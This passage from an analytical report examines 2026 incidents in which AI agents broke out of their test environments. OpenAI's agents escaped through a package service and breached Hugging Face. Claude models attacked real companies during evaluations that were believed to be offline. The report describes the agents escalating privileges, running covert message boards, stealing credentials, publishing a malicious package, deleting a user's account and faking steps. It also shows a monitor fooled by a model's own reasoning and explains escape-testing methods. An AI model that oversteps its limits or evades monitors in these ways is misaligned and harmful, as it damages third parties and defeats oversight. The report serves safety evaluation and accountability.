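Mythos 5 has the highest rate in every column, although Anthropic's chart of attempts to leave the sandbox puts the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 higher, at 70%. The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 depend heavily on the simulation, partly because Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity. Anthropic also used an AI auditor that tries to draw out bad behaviour, and warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. A figure such as 31% is therefore useful for comparing models in the same simulation, but does not predict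 how often a model will overstep its limits at work.

Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Eight production models never attacked the simulated company. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. This makes the production models' results more informative, because it shows that the simulation could bring out the behaviour in a model inclined towards it.

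Models may also hold back for different reasons. Opus 5.5's main stated reason for not attacking in UK AISI's scenarios was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. Both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 might start attacking if someone removed the obstacles, for example by giving it an account or connection it had lacked. So a low rate of attempts measured under one set of permissions may not hold under another.

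Asking a model about its intentions cannot replace testing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident, editing the notes to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person. Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

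### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may think the people and systems around it are simulated, and so take harmful actions it would otherwise avoid. It may also hold back if it thinks someone is checking its behaviour, or fail a capability test on purpose.

In Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation, every model that took a severely harmful action had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. In 89% of UK AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32% is hard to interpret.

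The low rates of newer models are also uncertain. In 2% of UK AISI's runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models behave better or are just better at recognising tests. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model suspected a simulation. This advice is sensible because Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated during the real incident.

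Earlier tests had given little warning. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8, but in the later simulation Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often. Anthropic says its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A low rate of attempts supports the claim that a model rarely oversteps its limits in situations like those tested, and these tests had left out an important one.

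### OpenAI's production set-up

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI found that this rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software used in its products, rather than the lighter set-up used to evaluate research models. OpenAI's report attributes this result to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage. Another passage attributes it to the set-up of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and calls the experiments preliminary.

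This is good evidence that the set-up can greatly change a model's propensity. But OpenAI does not give the original rate or the number of runs. If the original rate was 50%, a 100-fold fall would reduce it to 0.5%, or 50 attempts in 10,000 runs. The result also does not show that any of those attempts would fail.

The lower rate also does not apply to the research set-up, where the agents had escaped. OpenAI found that models there were more likely to probe their sandboxes when they worked for longer or faced very difficult tasks. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI considers these a significant cause of the probing. A developer who reports a low rate of attempts should therefore specify the set-up, the length of the runs and whether the tasks were solvable.

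### What would make a failed escape strong evidence

If testers have ruled out other explanations for a failed escape attempt, the failure is stronger evidence that the agent could not escape. They need to test the real environment or an exact copy, with the same permissions, credentials and shared services. If they replace the package service with a harmless imitation, they will not find a flaw in the real one. They also need a second barrier around the test, such as the virtual machines in SandboxEscapeBench, in case the agent succeeds.

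The test agent should be at least as capable as any agent that will run in the environment, and it should be a version that does not refuse to attempt escape. It should have many attempts and more computing time than it will have in real use. If agents will be able to share notes in real use, they should be able to do so in the test. Some agents should also start with information that a lucky agent might find, such as the package service's source code.

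Testers can check whether the agent is trying to escape by planting weaknesses of varying difficulty in some copies of the environment, without telling it which copies they changed. If the agent finds most of the planted weaknesses but does not escape from the unchanged copies, it probably had the skill to look for a way out and was trying to find one. Its failure to escape from the unchanged copies is only weak evidence that they are secure if it also misses most of the planted weaknesses.

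Someone must read the records to find out why each attempt ended. Marchand and colleagues count an attempt that crashes the sandbox as a failure, because in real use a crash would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable for estimating risk, but refusals, early exits and crashes are not evidence that an agent is unable to escape.

For the package service, a developer might then report: "In 2,000 attempts from 1 to 7 March, model M did not send data to an address of its choice from exact copies of this sandbox. In other copies, it found 19 of the 20 weaknesses we had planted." This is still a claim that the agent tried and failed, but it is a good reason to expect the same model to fail again in the same sandbox. It is a much weaker reason to expect the next model to fail.

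## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through a package service with its own internet connection, much like the one in the earlier example. Investigators have worked out what the agents could reach at each stage and how they got that access, so the incident shows how much more access agents can get than they have at the start.

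Most of the detail comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The same day, OpenAI published a shorter version for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and two METR staff members and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

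### What OpenAI had granted

OpenAI ran the agents' code in containers and controlled their network access separately. It intended some workloads to have no internet access, but many still needed software packages. OpenAI therefore hosted JFrog's package service, Artifactory, inside its research environment. Agents could request packages from Artifactory, which could fetch them from the internet. Many workloads used the same Artifactory credential.

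OpenAI meant most agents to work alone. But Wijk and colleagues point out that Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from another, so an agent could see which packages other agents had requested.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, the set of cybersecurity exercises described earlier. In each exercise, an agent must capture a flag by exploiting a particular flaw in a piece of software. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never intended to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the models' full abilities.

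### How the agents' access grew

Individual agents came and went, so this table describes what the agents could reach as a group.

| Date | What the agents already had | What they obtained | How their access grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May | A sandbox | Use of the package service, with a shared credential | OpenAI granted it |
| 12 May | The package service | A way to exchange messages | Through the service |
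| 26 May | The package service | Internet access | Through the service |
| 26 June | The shared credential | Administrator rights over the service | Privilege escalation |
| 5–6 July | All of the above | Nothing | OpenAI repaired the service, and their access shrank |
| 8 July | Package requests without the shared credential | Internet access and a new message board | Through the service |
| 10 July | Internet access | 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | Finding credentials |
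| 11 July | Those credentials | Secrets from Hugging Face's running systems | Through Hugging Face's own dataset service |
| 11–13 July | Those secrets | Wide control of Hugging Face's infrastructure | Finding credentials and privilege escalation |
| 13 July | Internet access and the rebuilt package service | Administrator rights over the package service again | Privilege escalation |
| 19 July | Material that earlier agents had left | Administrator rights once more | Finding a credential |

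The agents made their first gain without exploiting a security flaw. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not get, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own, using the shared credential OpenAI had given them for fetching packages. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, permission to use the service also gave the agents authority to communicate, although nobody had meant to grant it.

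On 26 May, agents got onto the internet through server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets a user make a server send requests on the user's behalf. Artifactory acted as a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story.

A month later, agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials, using the shared credential to get an administrator's. They created administrator accounts, and by 29 June they could run their own commands inside the service. They kept the service so busy that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI's responders then found the unauthorised access and took the service offline. They removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known weak points and brought up a fresh copy of the service, which also erased the message board.

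Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Early the next day, agents were online again through a different flaw in the same service. Within 16 hours they had started a new message board, where they wrote messages in the names of folders and did not need the shared credential.

On 9 July, the agents found an exposed login for an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI does not name, and used the account to store files. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for later attacks. The application did not require a login, and Modal's own platform was unaffected. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

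On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processed such files. Hugging Face's system returned the environment variables of the program that processed the dataset, which included credentials for the company's production systems. The agent did not have permission to read those variables, but the program did.

Agents then ran commands on 41 of the machines that processed datasets, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, databases and messaging platform. Hugging Face's first account of the intrusion, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with the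 company's public models or datasets.

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. By 19 July they had administrator rights over a cluster and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They created new connections between OpenAI's cloud systems and the internet, so a map of network routes drawn up before that day would have been out of date.

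On 7 July, an ExploitGym agent had access to the package service outside its sandbox but not to Hugging Face's production systems. Six days later, agents had taken private data and code from those systems. Each gain in access was one of the three kinds described at the start, and most depended on an earlier gain.

### "Direct" internet access

OpenAI's description of the sandbox changed over five weeks. On 21 July, in its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called it "a highly isolated environment" in which agents could use the network only to install packages through an internally hosted service. A week later, OpenAI added that the environment "did not provide the models with direct Internet access". The August technical report repeats that the workloads had no direct access, but says this restriction is insufficient when workloads can reach and exploit shared services that provide an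 indirect path outside.

The word "direct" makes the claim true, because the agents' containers had no internet connection of their own and their requests went through Artifactory. But a reader who overlooks the word will think the agents were offline. The July statement was better in one respect. It mentioned the package service, which gave readers a reason to ask what the service was connected to.

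"Highly isolated" is harder to defend. Agents had first got online through the same package service on 26 May, eight weeks before OpenAI used the phrase. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the service. This supports the claim that OpenAI knew of no way out when it tested the sandbox, but not the claim that no way out existed. According to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, JFrog's release notes for a repaired version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws.

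A more informative sentence would have been: "These workloads have no direct route to the internet, but they can send requests to a package service that has one, and we have not shown that they cannot misuse that service."

OpenAI also had evidence that the sandbox was failing to contain agents. In late May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios reported these warnings under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

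OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July or understand the significance of the agents' communication. One of them could have said in good faith that nobody had seen agents reach the internet, even though colleagues had seen it. Anyone who claims that nobody has seen something should specify whose observations the claim covers.

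### Failures that came before successes

The agents failed several times at things they or other agents later managed. OpenAI gives these examples, with times in UTC:

| What the agents wanted | Failure | Success | What was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access through the package service | 8 May | 26 May | Agents had shared information on the message board |
| The same, after the repair | 6 July, 12:56 | 8 July, 00:06 | They used a separate flaw |
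| Internet access after breaking out of a container | 9 July | Some time afterwards | The agent went through the package service instead |
| Administrator rights over the rebuilt service | After 16:03 on 9 July | 13 July | They used another flaw |

The second row shows most clearly why the wording of a test result matters. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, the new service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. About 35 hours later, an agent reached a public website. On the evening of 6 July, someone could truthfully have written that attempts to get out had failed, and a reader could easily have concluded that the repair had worked.

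OpenAI may have closed the routes it knew about, since the later success used a separate flaw. But the three earlier failures were not evidence that it had closed every route. Even if the attempts had been independent and conditions had stayed the same, three failures would have been consistent with a success rate as high as 63% per attempt, by the calculation used earlier for escape tests.

The repair may have withstood determined attempts for hours rather than a day and a half. Cybersecurity evaluations were paused on 6 July and restarted the next day, when researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents. The earliest agents in the data that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 on 7 July, three hours before the first success. Their data cover only agents that used the message board, so others may have started earlier.

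The failure on 9 July had a different cause. An agent had broken out of its container and taken full control of the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to go online from there, but they allowed it to reach Artifactory, which it then used to get online.

### A refusal that applied to one credential

An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol executed code on one of Hugging Face's production machines and obtained temporary credentials for that machine. With these, it could read information about the machine and its own workload. Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to list more of the cluster or read stored secrets.

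Other agents, running on the research model, did read stored secrets during the attack. They held different credentials, so their success does not show that the research model was better at getting past the refusal. Another GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a Hugging Face credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Agents running on the same model could therefore reach different things depending on their credentials.

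The refusal was a success for Hugging Face's controls. The temporary credential carried few rights, and the agent got no further with it. But the refusal shows only that the agent could not read the stored secrets with this credential. To claim that agents could not read the secrets at all, Hugging Face would also have needed to show that no agent could find a credential with more rights. When agents share what they find, the group's access depends on the most powerful credential that any of them finds.

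### Access left behind by earlier agents

On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running on a different OpenAI research model found material that earlier agents had left in a part of the package service that anyone could read without logging in. The material included an encrypted copy of the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials, and what was needed to decrypt and use it. The agents made themselves a new administrator credential, and Artifactory accepted it.

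The new model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, but its later training was different. OpenAI had not given the model the key, and the model had not stolen it, so neither a list of the credentials supplied to its run nor a test of the same model in a clean copy of the sandbox would have revealed its quickest route to administrator rights.

This makes the starting point of a "cannot" claim harder to specify, because it has to include everything that earlier agents left within reach as well as what the developer provides. This also makes access harder to take away. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to maintain a hidden foothold, because they could create new administrator credentials at any time. Deleting the accounts they had made would not have stopped them while the old key still worked.

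Agents can also pass on habits through training. In May and June, while agents were using the first message board and getting online through Artifactory, OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The July repair erased the messages but not what the model had learned. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. Some tasks had rewarded agents for succeeding by unintended routes.

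An agent's predecessors can belong to a different company. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, in the UK AISI exercise described earlier, reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

### The message board and the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents worked together and found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

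Agents spread access quickly through the board. Once one agent had posted a working credential or a tool, hundreds of others could use it, even if they lacked the skill or luck to find it themselves. Agents also handed over unfinished work. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a much larger computing budget, and the newcomer later directed many of the others.

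Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. For example, agents wanted to know how OpenAI's software would score their answers, but scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Several agents therefore left behind programs that would report to the board once scoring began. One report revealed part of the scoring command. No agent working alone could have learned this in time to use it, so tests of single agents would have underestimated what the group could learn.

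The agents' interest in scoring also explains much of the attack. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scoring software would check whether they had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents they examined attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scoring, whereas OpenAI's accounts emphasized the search for solutions more. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. They had nothing to gain from attacking Hugging Face, but it would have been wrong to infer that they would leave it alone, because they did not know this.

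OpenAI limited the investigation by Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. They did not examine the incidents during training in May or the attacks on OpenAI's systems after 13 July. They also did not assess the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of the safeguards, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so the public account of the failed attempts on 6 July and the recovered key on 19 July relies on OpenAI's own statements.

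The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several mistakes in this analysis, expected others, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained steps the agents had faked, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment. The rough counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the findings about motives, which depend more on the model's judgement.

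Hugging Face separately recorded more than 17,000 events during the intrusion and published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its agents had taken. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

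### Exercises that no model had solved

Much of the activity came from agents whose exercises may have been impossible. The 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of its exercises cannot be solved with the intended flaw.

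An agent with an impossible exercise keeps looking when an agent with a solvable one could have finished and stopped. Because the exercises involve flaws in existing software, it may try to download other versions or find instructions online. This leads it to the package service, where it may discover the message board. The agent that started the main board had already decided that its exercise was impossible, and it first posted a request for ideas.

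The earlier incidents in May also began with tasks that were unintentionally impossible. One was a spreadsheet task that linked to documents the agent could not open, and another required a missing file. In each case, the restriction on access made the task impossible and gave the agent a reason to get around the restriction. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Mythos Preview.

The figure of 47 does not separate the effect of an exercise's difficulty from the effect of time spent reasoning. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned, and an agent with an unsolvable exercise has more reason to use its whole budget. Removing impossible exercises would probably reduce the number of attempts to get out, but it would leave the routes open, and an agent with a hard but solvable exercise could still find them.

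### Missing safeguards and the need for packages

OpenAI stresses that these evaluations did not reflect the conditions in its products, because the agents ran without the filters, instructions and automatic review it uses for customers. OpenAI later ran its review system on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In the comparison of set-ups described earlier, OpenAI also found far fewer attempts to compromise outside systems under production conditions.

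This is a fair objection to using the incident to estimate how often OpenAI's products would behave this way, but it is a weaker defence of the sandbox. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards that discourage or block attacks, so the sandbox had to contain models that might attempt them. Better instructions would have made attempts rarer but would not have fixed the flaws in Artifactory.

OpenAI also says that its network controls "balanced security and utility" according to its understanding of the threat at the time. Some workloads needed packages or web pages, which is a reasonable explanation for connecting the agents to a package service. But a developer that accepts a risk in exchange for usefulness knows that the isolation is incomplete, so it has reason to describe the connection plainly. After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment.

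OpenAI's remaining argument is that the current version of its chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had such monitoring at the time but did not run it on these evaluations. The claim is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result may overstate how well it would detect a different kind of attack. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had let the evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June.

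## Anthropic's review of evaluations believed to be offline

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a package service to get online. Claude models got online much more easily during cybersecurity tests in the first half of 2026, because the test environments were already connected to the internet. Anthropic believed the environments were offline and had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access. It discovered the mistake in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search the records of its past runs. Developers also rely on such records when they claim that a model has never reached something.

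### A false statement in the prompt

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models' security skills. Each prompt described a fictional scenario and stated that Claude had no internet access, but set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Claude did have internet access, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration that neither had noticed.

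Before the review, Anthropic could have said in good faith that nobody had meant to give Claude internet access and that nobody had seen Claude use it. Irregular had not noticed, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact. But Anthropic's own transcripts had contained evidence of that use since January.

The false statement also affected how Claude behaved, because a model that believes it is offline has a reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. An unchecked claim about containment can therefore weaken the model's own caution, which is another protection.

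Anthropic also writes in the July report that these evaluations run on dedicated infrastructure that "has no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data". That may well be true, but Anthropic gives no evidence for it there, and it had been just as confident that the evaluations were offline.

### What Claude started with and what it gained

Anthropic has now found four incidents in seven runs. In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic described the first three incidents in July and the fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

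| Model | Runs | Way to the internet | What Claude gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A direct connection from its container | A real company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Credentials it found during the exercise | Code running on 15 outside machines, then a security company's credentials and live database |
| Internal research model | 1 | The machines it was meant to attack, which were online | Credentials, and one outside company's application and files |
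| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The same route as the research model | Administrator rights on an outside machine, more credentials and one person's personal information |

Opus 4.7's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. After failing to find the flag where it was supposed to look, the model found the real company's website and attacked that instead. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model also deleted a user's account and read users' chat histories.

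Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's database. According to Anthropic, the model did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package, so nobody could have put that database on a list of things the model might reach.

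The test environment automatically shut down the research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine online, scanned roughly 9,000 other targets, and stopped its attack only after recognising that it had broken into a real company's system. Anthropic first wrote that the model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, but corrected this a day later to say that it had tried several and got into one.

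The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept it running. It then found a way to get online and discovered a file containing an administrator's password.

The claim of "no internet access" was false in all four incidents, because each environment contained a route to the internet. Only Opus 4.7 had a direct connection. Mythos 5 needed one credential to reach the internet, and the other two models reached it through the machines they were supposed to attack, which is transitive access. An engineer who tried to load a web page from Claude's own container would have discovered the problem with Opus 4.7 but might have missed it in the other three incidents.

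Anthropic reports that in the first three incidents Claude got into outside systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Escape tests like those described earlier would have given little warning of this, because a model that fails them can still use an open connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction noting that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their test environment.

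### The flaw in the first search

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified the first three incidents. In total it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems.

Those 141,006 runs included only cybersecurity runs in which, according to Anthropic, "we believed Claude could have obtained internet access". The review was meant to check whether Anthropic's beliefs about access were right, but those same beliefs determined which runs it examined. It would therefore skip any run that Anthropic wrongly believed was sealed off.

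The search was still useful. Anthropic checked runs in which it had told Claude there was no internet access, rather than assuming its prompts were accurate. But the search relied on an incomplete list of runs.

In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of connected runs that its July search had missed, including the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic explains that it had relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Speed was a reasonable priority, as three organisations did not yet know that Claude had been in their systems. But the missed run came from the same partner's test environment as the other three incidents, and Claude had got out by the same route as the research model, a route Anthropic had known about since July.

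The omission also made the problem look more recent than it was. In July, Anthropic wrote that the earliest incidents dated to April. This was true of the incidents it had found, but the earliest one now known happened three months before those.

### The wider scan

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and records from training. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts.

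This approach largely avoids the flaw in the July search because it was not limited to runs that Anthropic thought might be connected. The scan found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity". The Next Web's headline *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* is misleading because Anthropic had found all four incidents before the scan began.

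Anthropic's wording does not rule out milder cases. If Claude was online by mistake for ten hours and spent them reading documentation, the run would not count as a severe incident, even though the statement in its prompt was false. Anthropic also describes what Claude did with internet access without saying how many runs had it, so the public does not know how often Anthropic was wrong about whether its evaluations were connected.

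Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of the scan. A scan that detects each incident independently with probability 0.47 would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result is consistent with a scan that misses about half of all incidents. The known incidents may also be easier than average to detect, since people had already found them by other means.

Some kinds of access would be hard to detect this way. An agent that sent data out through a package service might leave only package names in its transcript, with no web address for the first stage to detect. The second stage depends on Claude's judgement, which a transcript can mislead. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, also based on a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had written that its environment was simulated, and the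 monitor treated this as true. With Mythos 5's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The wider scan did find this incident, but it might miss another run with equally persuasive reasoning.

A careful summary of the scan would be that Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts with these methods and found seven runs in which Claude broke into outside systems. This is a claim about what Anthropic has seen, and a much better one than it could have made in July.

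### What a clean search would have shown

The July search found six runs, but suppose it had found none. Developers will often want to cite a clean search as evidence that their models stay offline.

By the calculation used earlier for failed escape attempts, if none of *n* runs contains an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate per run is about 3/*n*. For Anthropic's search, that is

3/141,006 ≈ 0.000021,

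or about 2 incidents in every 100,000 runs. That sounds very low, but at this rate ten million runs would contain about 210 incidents. A clean search of 141,006 runs would therefore not have ruled out hundreds of incidents in future use, let alone shown that Claude could not get online.

The rate Anthropic observed was twice as high, at six runs in 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000. On the same assumptions, the 95% upper bound is about 8 in 100,000, or 840 in ten million.

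All of these figures rely on three assumptions that do not hold here: the runs are independent, every run has the same chance of an incident, and the search detects every incident.

The six runs were not independent, because four came from a single exercise in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company each time. During one attack, Claude found accounts in the company's system with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. The four runs therefore provide much less information than four unrelated runs would, and the same is true of repeated runs of a harmless exercise.

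The risk also varied from run to run. Every known incident happened in a long run, and in most of them Claude had lost its target or could not reach it. A short run with a solvable exercise gives Claude less time and less reason to look elsewhere. If most of the 141,006 runs were like that, the average risk would understate the risk in the others.

The search may also have missed incidents in the runs it covered. If it had only a 50% chance of detecting each one, the highest incident rate consistent with finding none would double.

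The next table shows how much each problem could matter. Apart from the total number of runs, the figures are invented.

| Suppose that the search found nothing and | Effective number of runs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| every assumption holds | 141,006 | 2 in 100,000 runs |
| the search detects half of all incidents | 70,503 | 4 in 100,000 runs |
| the runs are 1,410 exercises, each repeated 100 times with the same result | 1,410 | 2 in 1,000 exercises |
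| only 1,000 of the runs were connected | 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 connected runs |

The last row matters most for claims about access. An incident requires an open connection and a model that misuses it. If *c* is the share of runs that were connected and *a* is the share of connected runs in which Claude broke into something, the overall incident rate is *c* × *a*. Anthropic observed a rate of about 4 in 100,000 but has not published *c*. If a tenth of the runs were connected, *a* would be about 4 in 10,000. If only 100 runs were connected, *a* would be 6%. The overall rate alone therefore cannot show whether the environments were sealed, which depends on *c*, or whether Claude would behave well online, which depends on *a*.

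Searching more transcripts does not solve this problem. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million, a rate roughly 2,900 times lower than in the July search. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from tasks unrelated to attacking computers, and not because Claude had become any safer.

### Anthropic's two explanations

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed operations and the harness (the software around the model) rather than the model's alignment. On this view, people had left a connection open and given Claude false information, and Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic added that its newest model, the research model, had stopped once it realised that its target was real.

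On 9 September, Anthropic revised this explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had written. It now attributed the behaviour to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning that Claude interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, meaning that it was willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

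The evidence about Mythos 5 is the most convincing. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted only about 1% that way. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 was more likely to mention this possibility but continued about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

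Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. In unaltered replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing a long-established business made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases were limited to reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

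The replays also made the research model's original decision to stop less encouraging. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a task without penalty once it had become impossible, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target every time. This result and Opus 4.6's failed attempts to abandon its own task suggest that a working exit would be an easy way to reduce the number of agents that look for other routes.

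These results have limits. Most replays began partway through a run, so the model may have just continued its behaviour from earlier in that run, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the answers. Anthropic has studied the Opus 4.6 incident much less thoroughly than the others. Mythos 5 was also unusually willing to overstep its limits in simulations built from scratch, as described earlier.

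Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and it has since set requirements for outside partners that test its models. Both explanations can be true, since a connection can be open by mistake and a model can also use it recklessly. But the revision makes mistakes about access more serious, because the September evidence gives readers much less reason than they had in July to expect that a model that finds itself online by accident will notice and stop.

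### METR's investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published findings by early December 2026. In October, Anthropic also gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

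Access to a wider range of transcripts matters because Anthropic's first selection was the weak point of its own review. Anthropic had already discovered the missed runs by preparing for outside scrutiny.

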